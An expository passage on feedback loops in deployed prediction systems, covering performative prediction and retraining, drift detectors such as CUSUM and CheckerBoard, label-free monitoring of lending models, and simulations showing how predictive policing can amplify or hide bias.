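So far the model has affected which outcomes the lender sees, but not whether people repay. Performative prediction covers the case where it affects both. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicts a data point z. Retraining fits the next model to the data the current one produces:

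θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θₜ)

A performatively stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged:

θ_PS = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ_PS)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss on the data it produces itself:

θ_PO = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ)

When we compare candidates, the data stay fixed at D(θ_PS) under the definition of stability but change with each candidate under the definition of optimality.

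For example, suppose a lender gives all its borrowers the same predicted default risk θ, and that a higher prediction raises interest rates and therefore defaults. The true default rate is 0.1 + 0.5θ. If the lender starts with θ = 0, then 10% default, so it retrains to θ = 0.10. Then 15% default, and after the next retraining 17.5% do. With repeated retraining, the prediction approaches 20%, where it equals the true default rate and the model is stable.

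With squared error as the loss, the stable model's average loss is 0.16. If the lender had kept predicting zero risk, 10% of borrowers would have defaulted and the loss would have been 0.10, the lowest possible. But when the lender tests a prediction of zero on its existing records, where 20% default, the loss is 0.20. The stable model therefore looks better than the optimal one in every test that uses data collected under it. The optimal model has a lower loss because it makes defaults rarer and so easier to predict. It isn't more accurate in the ordinary sense, since it predicts no defaults and 10% of borrowers default.

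The stable model also hides some kinds of drift. Suppose interest rates stop affecting defaults while the economy worsens, so that the default rate becomes 20% whatever the lender predicts. With θ at 0.20, the records look the same as before, but cutting interest rates would no longer prevent defaults.

Retraining settles down only under certain conditions. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, summarise the original analysis from 2020, which defines a number

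ρ = L·s/c

Here L bounds how far the data distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit, s bounds how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the data, and c is the minimum curvature of the loss. If ρ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ, so all starting models converge to the same stable model. In the lending example, each round halves the distance.

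The condition fails whenever someone acts on a cutoff, because a tiny change in the prediction can then change the outcome a lot. For example, a hospital might treat patients whose predicted risk is above 30%. One group has a 40% risk without treatment and 10% with it. If the model predicts 40%, the hospital treats them and sees 10%. It then retrains the model to predict 10%, stops treating them and sees 40% again, so no single prediction is stable.

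### Separating the prediction from its effect

The stable lender could tell the two explanations of its 20% default rate apart if it knew how defaults respond to predictions. But records from a fixed prediction rule do not contain this information, and the proof by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues shows why. Let M(x, ŷ) be the expected outcome for a person with details x who receives prediction ŷ. If the prediction is always f(x), consider another function,

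h(x, ŷ) = M(x, f(x))

which ignores ŷ. It fits every record exactly as well as M does, because in the records ŷ always equals f(x). Yet h implies that changing the prediction would change nothing. This is again a failure of positivity, with predictions in place of loans, because each kind of person has only ever received one prediction.

The error becomes visible when the lender changes its model. If each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate, and the new model's predictions are ten points lower, forecasts based on the old records will be five points too high. An error detector may raise an alarm even though nothing outside the lender has changed.

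Adding randomness to the decisions solves the problem. The lender from earlier set its interest rate at half the risk score, and its records fitted two opposite explanations. Suppose it now randomly raises or lowers each rate by one percentage point. Borrowers with the same score then pay one of two interest rates, two points apart, and any difference in default rates between the two groups must come from the interest. The difference will be zero if interest has no effect, and eight points if each point of interest adds four points to the default rate.

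To apply this knowledge to a new model, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues require output overlap, which means that the old, randomised model must have had some chance of making any prediction the new one will make. An experiment that varies rates by one point either way cannot show what happens if they rise by five. Random noise with no upper limit would in principle cover every case, but large deviations would be very rare.

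A complicated prediction rule can sometimes replace randomness. Suppose the interest rate is 0.5x + 0.1x², where x is the risk score, and the lender knows that defaults rise linearly with both x and the rate. Any curve in the relation between score and defaults must then come from the interest rate, so the lender can work out the separate effects of the score and the rate. But if the direct effect of x is also curved, the lender will wrongly attribute that curve to the interest rate.

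Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on census income data with simulated effects of prediction. They gave an ordinary machine-learning model the earlier predictions as an extra input and tested it on data from a different predictor. When the earlier predictions were random, discrete or sufficiently complex, the model's results carried over to the new data. Otherwise, including them made the results worse. This approach requires a record of each prediction, and the researchers call for organisations to change their data collection practices to keep one.

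### Retraining towards a stable signal

Retraining also produces variation, because each new version of a model makes different predictions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that this can be enough to overcome even a very strong influence of the model on the data. In the main example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently. Average watch time is

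m = αf* + βfₜ

where f* is the video's quality, which does not depend on the model, and fₜ is the current prediction. The numbers α and β set the strength of each. Hardt calls f* the stable signal.

The platform retrains by choosing, for each video, the prediction a that minimises

(a − m)² + δa²

The term δa² is a penalty on large predictions, a common technique called regularization. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = m/(1 + δ), so the update rule is

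fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ)/(1 + δ)

This rule leaves only the prediction αf*/(1 + δ − β) unchanged, and each round multiplies the distance from it by β/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. The platform chooses δ, so it can make the penalty large enough to ensure convergence for any β. The limit is a multiple of f*, so the platform eventually ranks videos by quality, however misleading its first model was.

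The table shows this for α = 1, β = 3 and δ = 5. Video A has twice the quality of video B, but the first model strongly favours B.

| Retraining round | Prediction for A (quality 2) | Prediction for B (quality 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 3.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Limit | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The model ranks the videos correctly from the fifth round on, but its predicted watch times are always wrong. In the limit, people watch A for 4 units of time and B for 2, each six times as long as predicted. A detector that compared predictions with outcomes would report a large error every month unless the platform allowed for the penalty. Without the penalty, the only performatively stable predictions would be −1 for A and −0.5 for B, which puts the worse video first, so predictions can be stable and still rank the videos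 wrongly when the model's influence is this strong.

If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale each new model to a fixed overall size. Hardt proves that this works for any positive β unless the first model is the exact opposite of the signal, but it may be slow. The proof measures error as the tangent of half the angle between the model and the signal. If the model's influence is nine times as strong as the signal, the proof guarantees that this error falls by at least 10% per round. At that rate, it takes 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its initial value.

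Hardt can also recover β without randomisation. In the table, the prediction for A changes by 0.33 in the first round and 0.17 in the second. The ratio of the second change to the first is one half, and multiplying it by 1 + δ = 6 gives β = 3. This is consistent with the impossibility result of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, which concerns records from a single prediction rule. Hardt uses several rules in succession, much as control engineers learn from switching between controllers. The method works only while the predictions are changing, so with real, noisy data it would become unreliable as retraining converged.

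The theorem assumes common support, which means that every kind of case must keep appearing in the training data whichever model is in use. The model may make a case rarer, because the best prediction for a video does not depend on how many people watched it. But if nobody sees a video, there is no watch time to average, and every prediction for it fits the data equally well. The penalty doesn't help, since it applies only to cases in the data. For the same reason, the theorem does not cover the lender's refused applicants, so it does not solve the problem of selective labels.

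The theorem also requires the model's influence to be the same for every case to guarantee the correct ranking. Hardt works out what happens when it differs. Suppose β is 1 for video A and 5 for video B, perhaps because B has a striking thumbnail that works well in a prominent position. With δ = 5, the predictions converge to 2/(6 − 1) = 0.4 for A and 1/(6 − 5) = 1 for B, which puts the videos in the wrong order.

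Drift causes a further problem. Suppose that the predictions have converged as in the table and that the watch time of video A then rises from 4 to 4.67. Its quality may have risen from 2 to 2.67, or β may have risen from 3 to 4. If only one of them changed, once, later rounds would show which. But if both keep changing, each round provides one new equation,

watch time = signal + β · prediction

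with two new unknowns. Any history of watch times fits a story in which the model has no influence and all the changes come from the signal. Hardt shows that the ratio of successive updates then no longer gives β without further assumptions about how signal and influence change.

As long as the penalty stays large enough, two platforms that retrain under the same changing conditions will eventually make the same predictions, even if they start with different models. Retraining can therefore correct a poor initial model and track a changing signal, but it cannot distinguish intrinsic drift from performative drift. Hardt applies the same mathematics to language models trained partly on their own output.

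### Fewer deployments and wider margins of error

In autumn 2026, Farina and Perdomo asked how many models an organisation must deploy to reach stability when cutoffs or a model's strong influence on its data rule out ordinary retraining. Their answer relies on randomising between models. A mixture of models is performatively stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the combined data the mixture produces.

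The hospital that had no stable prediction has a stable mixture of two models, one that predicts a risk of exactly 30% and one that predicts slightly more. It could use the higher prediction for a third of patients, chosen at random, and would then treat only that third. The treated patients would have a risk of 10% and the others 40%. The overall rate would be 30%, so both models would be almost exactly right on average. If the hospital draws separately for each patient, it also gets a randomised trial, and could tell from the treated patients' outcomes if the treatment stopped working.

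Farina and Perdomo prove that for a model with d parameters and a convex loss, about d·log(1/ε) deployments are enough to find a mixture within ε of stability, no matter how the data respond to the model. Earlier methods needed a number of deployments that grew as a power of 1/ε. When ε is at most 1/d, no method can do much better in the worst case. If ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model. When ρ is well above 1, finding a single stable model can belong to a class of problems for which no efficient method is known.

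With ten parameters and ε = 0.001, the formula gives roughly 70 deployments, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large social media platform might manage a few dozen a year. At that rate, 70 deployments would take about two years, and the theorem assumes that data respond to models in the same way throughout. A stable mixture also has the same weakness as a stable model, because its own data give no reason to replace it with a better one.

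Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, calculate how uncertain a repeatedly retrained model is. Each model comes from a finite sample, so it contains some error. That error changes the next round's data and carries over into the next model. In the lending example, where a change in θ moves the next θ by half as much, the variance V of the error follows

Vₜ₊₁ = σ² + 0.25·Vₜ

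where σ² is the variance from one round's sampling. It settles at 1.33σ². A lender that considers only the latest sample will calculate a 95% confidence interval that contains the true value about 91% of the time. If each change in θ moved the next one by 0.9 instead of 0.5, the interval would contain it only about 61% of the time. The lender might then mistake ordinary fluctuations for drift.

Gao and colleagues found substantial errors of this kind in simulations, including one based on a study of school students and another in which a system chose a language model to answer each question. The usual intervals covered the best model for the latest data about as often as they should, but missed the stable model much more often. To correct the intervals, the analyst has to know how strongly the data respond to the model. Gao and colleagues estimate this by deploying slightly altered versions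 of the policy, a form of deliberate exploration.

The method also assumes that every possible observation has some chance of occurring whichever model is in use. A lender with a hard cutoff violates this assumption, because moving the cutoff from 10% to 9% removes all borrowers between those values from the data.

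## Experiments with drift detectors inside the loop

The proofs concern what could be detected with unlimited data, but a detector in use has to produce a result after a limited number of cases, and the model it monitors may be changing in the meantime. Researchers have studied detectors under these conditions mostly in simulations, where they know exactly when the drift began.

### How a cumulative detector works

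Many error detectors are relatives of CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a method that dates from the 1950s. It keeps a running total S of how many more mistakes a model has made than usual. Let e(t) be 1 if the model gets case t wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + e(t) − p₀ − δ)

where p₀ is the normal error rate and δ is a small tolerance. The detector raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold λ.

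Suppose a model normally gets 10% of cases wrong and δ is 0.01. Each mistake adds 0.89 to the total and each correct prediction subtracts 0.11. At the normal error rate, S tends to fall by 0.01 per case, so it usually stays low. If the error rate jumps by Δe, S starts to rise by an average of Δe − δ per case, and the expected delay before an alarm is about

λ/(Δe − δ)

With a threshold of λ = 50, the alarm takes about 156 cases if the error rate jumps from 10% to 43%, 500 if it jumps to 21%, and 5,000 if it only reaches 12%. A lower threshold shortens the delay but makes a chance run of mistakes more likely to set off the alarm. The average wait for a false alarm grows exponentially with λ, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. This favors a high threshold, but only if the error rate stays high until the alarm.

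### A forest that recovers too quickly

Minato and colleagues tested what happens when the error rate falls again first. Their model was an adaptive random forest, in which ten decision trees vote on each prediction. After each new outcome, the trees update their leaves, the end points that hold their predictions. Each tree also has a drift detector. When the detector signals possible drift, the forest trains a replacement tree in the background and swaps it in if the detector confirms the drift. A separate CUSUM monitor, of the kind that would alert human operators, tracked the same stream of right and wrong predictions.

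Each simulated case had two random inputs, and its true label was positive if their sum was above 0. At a known moment, the researchers raised that cutoff. The input distribution stayed the same, so only P(Y|X) changed. Raising the cutoff to 1, for example, makes the old rule wrong in 26% of cases. They varied the resulting jump in the error rate from 2 to 50 percentage points and tried three alarm thresholds.

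| Threshold λ | Drifts detected |
|---|---|
| 50 | Under 1%, whatever the size of the jump |
| 25 | None below 11 points, 92% near 33 points, 4% at 50 points |
| 8 | Nearly all above 15 points, but with many false alarms on noisy data |

At the middle threshold, the monitor missed the largest changes almost as often as the smallest. Its running total peaked at an average of about 5 for a jump of 3 points and about 33 for jumps of 19 to 25 points, but only 19 for a jump of 50 points. The forest learned so fast from a big change that it made fewer extra mistakes overall, which kept the total lower.

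The design may exaggerate this effect. Raising the cutoff also makes positive labels rarer, and at a jump of 50 points almost every case is negative. This makes the new rule very easy to learn, but large changes in other settings may not be.

Minato and colleagues replayed the same streams with some of the forest's mechanisms switched off to find out which ones removed the evidence of drift. Leaf updates in the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in excess error and the first tree replacement for only 0.71%, but that replacement had a large effect on the alarms. With a threshold of 50 and a jump of 33 points, the monitor detected 49 of 100 drifts when the forest could not replace any trees, 18 when it could replace one, and none when it worked normally. In many runs, the monitor's total was probably so close to the threshold that losing a little evidence prevented an alarm.

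The same thing happened on simulated financial series. The Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, detected 932 of 1,080 drifts when it monitored a single ordinary tree, 913 when it monitored a forest without internal detectors, and none when it monitored the adaptive forest. But a forest without internal detectors stays inaccurate for longer, and after the largest shift in the earlier experiment its accuracy was about 24 points lower than the adaptive forest's.

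Another solution is to change the monitor. ADWIN compares the average error in older and newer parts of a window of recent cases instead of building up a total. It caught 1,063 of the 1,080 drifts with the adaptive forest. KSWIN, which compares whole distributions in a similar way, caught all of them, but it raised eight or nine false alarms per thousand cases on streams where the model already made some mistakes.

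False alarms were also the main problem on more realistic data. The INSECTS benchmark contains sensor recordings of insects at controlled temperatures. The models misclassified 16% to 26% of cases even before any drift. On a version with one gradual change, the Page–Hinkley test raised 7 alarms with a single tree and 86 with the adaptive forest. The forest kept treating noise as drift and replacing trees, and each new tree made a burst of mistakes before it had learned enough.

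Lowering the threshold therefore solves only part of the problem. In the simulations, a threshold of about 22 caught 95% of drifts that raised error by 20 to 40 points and kept false alarms within the researchers' limit. For jumps below 12 points, no threshold did both. Error barely rose in three versions of a bank fraud benchmark, so they could not show whether the blind spot occurs in fraud detection.

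All these experiments assume that each outcome arrives before the next prediction. A delay would probably shrink this blind spot. If outcomes arrive 200 cases late, the forest makes 200 predictions before it receives any evidence of the change, and the monitor eventually receives all 200 results. With a jump of 33 points, these results add about 64 to the total, which is more than the highest threshold in the table, so the monitor would still raise an alarm, though late. The blind spot is therefore most likely where feedback is almost immediate, as with clicks on adverts.

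Late labels also delay drift detection. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested a detector that compares windows of labelled data. It reacted after 1,300 cases when labels were immediate, and after 2,300 and 3,300 cases when labels came 1,000 and 2,000 cases late, respectively. In an experiment in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021), late labels led to longer periods in which a model did worse than a coin toss. *On the impact of industrial delays when mitigating distribution drifts*, a study of real financial systems, notes that earlier research on detectors and periodic retraining had left out such delays.

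### When a missed alarm matters

The forest's accuracy recovered without an alarm, so it is reasonable to ask what an alarm would have added. If the CUSUM total never reaches 50, the model has made at most about 50 more mistakes than usual, plus up to one for every 100 cases because of the tolerance. A company that only wants accurate predictions might be happy with that.

In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) question whether a deployed system needs a drift detector at all. They compared 22 methods on 11 data streams, including electricity prices, weather and the INSECTS recordings. An adaptive random forest had the best median rank, but an ordinary random forest retrained at regular intervals on all past data came close. When the adaptive forest could update only at the same intervals, it lost much of its advantage. On forest cover data, its accuracy fell from 89%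 to 70%, while the ordinary forest scored 79%. They also note that on real data nobody usually knows when drift occurred, so it is hard to check whether an alarm was right.

Another reason to monitor a model is to find out what has changed. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* treats this as a separate task from keeping the model accurate, and considers error-based detectors generally unsuitable for it. A lender's model may adapt to a recession within days, but the lender still needs to know about the recession to decide how much money to set aside for losses.

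Average accuracy can also recover while some people continue to get worse predictions. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) tracks errors separately in subgroups and finds drifts that the overall figures do not show. Suppose the error rate rises by 30 percentage points in a group that makes up 3% of cases. The overall rate then rises by only 0.9 points. This is below the one-point tolerance in the CUSUM example, so the CUSUM total would not tend to rise, however long the problem lasted.

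A silent recovery is most worrying when the model caused the drift. If the interest rates a model sets are making borrowers default, and it quickly learns to predict the extra defaults, it will look accurate again while the rates keep rising. An alarm would at least give someone a reason to look for the cause.

### Alternating predictions to find the cause

CheckerBoard, a method by Gower-Winter and colleagues, looks for the cause by interfering with the predictions. It works in three stages.

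First, it replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern, dividing the range of one input into bands and giving neighbouring bands opposite predictions. After a set number of cases, 1,000 in most of the experiments, it swaps the predictions. For example, for 1,000 applicants a lender could approve those with incomes below a threshold and refuse those above it, then do the reverse for the next 1,000.

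The second stage compares the first 100 cases in each of these trials with the last 100 to measure how the mix of cases changed. For each class, it records the changes separately for correct and incorrect predictions. In the third stage, a statistical test checks whether the two sets of changes differ. If approving low-income applicants encourages similar people to apply, their share should grow while the lender approves them and stop growing after the swap. If an economic change is bringing in more of them instead, the timing of that growth should not depend on the lender's decisions.

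Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, in which certain predictions made similar cases more common. The method reliably detected this feedback when the feedback was strong and the trials were long enough. When there was no feedback, it still reported feedback in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment. The researchers consider this rate low, but the test's significance level was 1%, so 20% is much higher than a user would expect.

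The bigger difficulty is that so many cases have to be taken from the ordinary model. The researchers randomly assigned each case to either the pattern or a simple model that predicted one class above zero and the other below it.

| Share of cases given to the ordinary model | Drift detected with two bands | Drift detected with four bands |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 58% | 100% |
| 50% | 4% | 12% |
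| 99% | 2% | 0% |

When the model took 50% of cases, CheckerBoard did no better than false alarms alone might have done. This is partly because fewer cases follow the pattern, so the pattern creates weaker feedback. The model's own feedback also pushes the data towards a stable state, where the mix of cases hardly changes and there is no drift left to find. When the model guessed at random, and so created no feedback of its own, it could take up to 75% of cases before detection dropped much. CheckerBoard therefore seems better suited to a new system than to one that has been running for years.

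Ordinary detectors gave mixed results on the same streams. ADWIN detected feedback from the simple model better than CheckerBoard did, except when the feedback was weakest, but it cannot identify what caused a change. DDM detected nothing because it looks for rising errors, and feedback that makes predictions come true does not raise the error rate.

External changes can still cause CheckerBoard to give wrong results. It worked well under sudden shifts unless they came more often than the swaps. But if a cluster of cases happens to move from one band to another during a trial, the method can report feedback that isn't there or fail to detect feedback that is. It also requires data on whether each prediction was correct, which a lender cannot get for applicants it refuses.

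No real data set with known feedback was available, so the researchers added artificial feedback to three existing ones. The method worked almost perfectly on data about drinking water and loans, except when feedback was very weak. It failed on credit card data, where only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent. The tests show the method can find the kind of feedback the researchers programmed. It is still unknown how strong such feedback is in real systems and whether it takes this form.

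No one appears to have independently tested CheckerBoard since, or tried it in a live system, where it would have to make some deliberately wrong predictions. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, instead trains a neural network to reverse the effects of feedback. It still found no public data set with known performative drift. In its simulations, based on credit records, retraining the model after every round kept accuracy steady but also changed the direction of the drift. After ten rounds, the data had moved about 18% further from their starting point than when the original model stayed in place.

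### Monitoring without outcomes

Anything a lender calculates from applications alone stays the same if only P(Y|X) changes. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, checked this on 1.37 million LendingClub loans from 11 years. Four monitors tracked the inputs, the model's scores, the uncertainty of its predictions and the distribution of its confidence. When Solozobov changed the outcomes but not the inputs, all four gave exactly the same readings in every period.

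This result was certain in advance. Comparing the predictions of two models would work no better, because they too depend only on the applications. In another part of the experiment, Solozobov made the same changes to the inputs in two scenarios but changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in only one of them. The monitors reacted strongly to both. One standard measure of change in the inputs rose by up to 1.84, and lenders commonly treat a value above 0.2 as a warning. But because the inputs were identical, no monitor of this kind could show which scenario had made the model wrong.

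Input changes help a lender detect a change in P(Y|X) only if the lender has reason to think the two occur together. Even then, ordinary input changes can mask the ones that accompany a change in P(Y|X). By the later periods, ordinary changes had pushed Solozobov's combined warning score to its maximum, so it could no longer rise when something worse happened.

Outcome data make it possible to distinguish the two kinds of drift. Oda trains one classifier to tell old cases from recent ones using only the inputs, and another using both inputs and outcomes. If the second classifier does better, P(Y|X) has changed. In simulations, this method found all 30 drifts, classified them correctly and raised no false alarms in 40 runs. A detector that used only inputs missed every pure change in P(Y|X).

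The type of change affected whether retraining was worthwhile. On one stream where P(Y|X) changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60% to 86%. Where only the inputs changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by 0.2 points. But Oda's method recommends retraining whenever P(Y|X) changes, without identifying the cause, and retraining could make matters worse if the cause is the lender's own interest rates.

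Oda's detector can also report that old and recent cases are too different to compare. If hardly any recent applicants resemble earlier ones, there is too little data to tell whether similar people still repay at the same rate. The second classifier has no outcomes for the 3,000 applicants the lender refuses each month.

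## Simulations and field trials of predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen next, and police departments use the forecasts to decide where to patrol. Officers record some of the crime they come across, and those records feed the next forecast. This creates a closed loop similar to the lender's, except that the data also includes crimes the public reports by phone, even in areas without patrols. How much the loop distorts the data therefore depends on what share of the records comes from patrols. Researchers and vendors have argued about this since 2016.

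### The Oakland simulation

The argument began when Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested the algorithm of PredPol, then one of the largest American vendors, on drug crime in Oakland, California. The algorithm divides a city into squares and predicts the crime rate in square n at time t as

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the square's background rate, and the sum runs over the past crimes recorded there, at times tᵢ. Each recorded crime raises the prediction by θω, and the increase fades at rate ω. The formula comes from the study of earthquakes and their aftershocks. It has no term for how often police visited the square.

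Lum and Isaac combined a synthetic population of Oakland with a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each square used drugs, which gave them a measure of drug crime that did not depend on the police. Their estimates were fairly even across the city, but the police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011, it targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

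This first experiment contained no feedback loop, because the simulated patrols did not change the records. The algorithm reproduced a pattern already in the records. In a second experiment, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes recorded in each targeted square and used the extra records in later forecasts. The gap between the predicted crime rates in targeted squares and elsewhere then kept growing. Because the 20% was an assumption, the experiment shows what happens if patrols find more crime but does not measure how much more they find.

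Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) report in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* that PredPol replied that it did not use data on drug offences or arrests. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum and Isaac did the work, answers in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the loop would occur even if the estimates of drug use were wrong, because even perfectly representative records would become unrepresentative once targeted patrols started adding to them. In *Human in the Loop*, Isaac (2018) cites emails from 2012–13 in which a PredPol lobbyist told the San Francisco police that the company could predict drug crime.

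### Two areas and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing with one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains one ball for each recorded incident, labelled with its area. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits that area. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in area A and λ_B in area B, and adds another ball with the same label if a crime is found.

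If the two areas have equal crime rates, A's share of the patrols converges to a random number with a Beta(n_A, n_B) distribution, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls for A and B at the start. With one ball each, every split is equally likely. With 10 balls for A and 990 for B, A will probably end up with between 0.5% and 1.7% of patrols, although it has just as much crime as B.

If the two areas' crime rates differ at all, the officer eventually goes only to the area with more crime. With rates of 10% in area A and 11% in area B, B should get 52% of patrols, in proportion to its crime, but in the limit it gets all of them.

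That limit can be extremely far away. Each area gains balls in proportion to its crime rate times the number of balls it already has, so on average

A/A₀ = (B/B₀)^(λ_A/λ_B)

where A₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers. If both areas start with 500 balls, B reaches two thirds of the total after about 1.5 million more incidents, and 90% after about 17 trillion. No police department will ever see the runaway that the theorem describes for 10% and 11%. At rates this close, luck in the first few records matters much more.

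Patrols concentrate on one area faster when crime rates differ more between areas and old records lose their weight. Ensign and colleagues simulated two parts of Oakland with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, starting from 609 and 379 recorded incidents. Each record had a 1% chance of being deleted each day, to imitate software that uses only recent data. Patrols in proportion to crime would have gone to the first area 56.7% of the time, but within 1,000 simulated days the patrols converged on that area completely. Once all of an area's records have been deleted, the simulation never sends patrols there again, whatever happens to its crime rate.

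### When crime rises in a neglected area

Ensign and colleagues keep the crime rates constant, but their model can also show what happens under drift. Suppose A has 10 balls and B has 990 when A's true crime rate rises from 10% to 30%, while B's stays at 11%. A should now get 73% of patrols, but it gets 1%. To find when A draws level, set both counts to N in the equation above:

N/10 = (N/990)^(0.30/0.11)

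Taking logarithms gives

ln N = (2.727 · ln 990 − ln 10)/1.727 ≈ 9.558

so N is about 14,158. A needs about 14,150 more recorded incidents, and B gains about 13,170 in the meantime, which makes some 27,300 in all. Dividing each number by the area's crime rate gives the visits required, about 47,000 to A and 120,000 to B. A department that made 100 visits a day would take more than four and a half years. Luck would make some runs faster and others slower, especially while A has only a few balls.

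A detector that monitored the overall rate of discovered crime would have little evidence of the change, because the rate at first rises only from 110 to about 112 incidents per 1,000 visits. The change would be easy to see if the department also recorded the visits on which the officer found nothing. After about 4,200 visits in total, the officer has been to A about 60 times and found crime on about 18 of those visits, compared with the six expected at the old rate. The urn misses this because it compares incident counts rather than incidents per visit.

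Ensign and colleagues correct the urn by taking visits into account. If the officer visits A with probability x, the corrected urn keeps each incident discovered in A with probability 1 − x, and each one discovered in B with probability x. The average number of balls added per day is then

for A: x · λ_A · (1 − x)

for B: (1 − x) · λ_B · x

and the ratio between them is λ_A/λ_B, whatever x is. Dividing each incident by the probability of the visit that found it would have the same effect. This is the weighting that a lender could use after approving some applicants by lottery.

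In the drift example, the correction lets A catch up with B after about 32,000 visits instead of 167,000. It still takes that long because the officer rarely visits A at first and the urn keeps B's 990 old records. In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urns settled close to the true shares of crime. The correction also worked when Ensign and colleagues filtered the data going into PredPol's algorithm in the same way, although the forecasts remained noisy.

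If the department instead always patrols the area with the higher count, the officer goes only to B, and A's count stays at 10 even if its crime rate rises to 100%. The correction cannot help in this pure case of selective labels, because there are no discoveries in A to reweight.

Real patrol software is closer to this second rule than to the urn. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) describes a Los Angeles trial in which officers received a daily map of the 20 highest-risk boxes in their division. If the software used only crimes discovered on those patrols as data, a box that dropped off the map might never return, but calls from the public can bring it back.

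### Reported and discovered crime

The main defence of predictive policing is that many systems learn from victims' reports rather than arrests. Akpinar and colleagues cite PredPol as well as Azavea, which created the rival product HunchLab and said it relied on victims' reports of property and violent crime. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), around 80% of reported crimes come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police at the scene.

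Ensign and colleagues extend the urn to cover this case. Let w_d be the weight of discovered incidents in the data and w_r = 1 − w_d the weight of reported ones. Visiting officers discover incidents at rates d_A and d_B, while residents report them at rates r_A and r_B whether or not an officer comes. In the long run, A's share of patrols x satisfies

D·x² − (D + R)·x + w_r·r_A = 0

where D = w_d(d_B − d_A) and R = w_r(r_A + r_B). The table gives the solution between 0 and 1 for the two earlier examples, assuming that residents report and officers discover crime at the true rates.

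| Weight of discovered incidents | A's share of patrols, rates 10% and 11% | A's share of patrols, rates 30% and 11% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the correct share) | 47.6% | 73.2% |
| 6% | 47.5% | 73.7% |
| 50% | 46.4% | 80.5% |
| 90% | 37.6% | 94.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

On these assumptions, the defenders are largely right. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports reduce the feedback without removing it, but the remaining error is small even with equal weights. Reports also help with drift, because A's residents keep reporting crime while the officer is elsewhere. With equal weights, A would catch up with B after about 9,000 visits.

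The defence is much weaker for offences that nobody reports. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), about a field trial in Pittsburgh, accepts that loops are possible when the data consist of victimless crimes such as drug offences. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) raises the same concern about offences that police discover through stop and search. For such crimes, the weight of discovered incidents is close to 100%, so the bottom of the table applies.

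The formula also assumes that reports reflect the true crime rate, and they often don't. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey of about 10,000 residents. Depending on the district, 13% to 33% of victims had reported the crime to the police. The researchers trained a model similar to PredPol's on four years of simulated victim reports, excluding crimes discovered by police, and had it choose 50 hot spots a day. In Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported, the model predicted only 20% of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28% did, it predicted 126%. A model trained on all crimes, reported or not, predicted roughly the right numbers.

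Feedback does not amplify the error in this simulation, but more data would not correct it either. If two areas have equal crime and their residents report 13% and 28% of it, a system that allocates patrols in proportion to reports alone will always give the first area 32% of them. Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This made the number of hot spots in each district more accurate but often picked the wrong places within it, because the survey was not detailed enough to show differences between neighbourhoods.

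Unequal reporting can also hide drift. If crime in an area doubles while the share of victims who report it halves, the number of reports stays the same. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) offers a partial check that compares an area's records with those of similar areas and flags records that look unusual. The check doesn't estimate how much crime is missing from the records, and it probably wouldn't detect a change in reporting that affected all similar areas equally.

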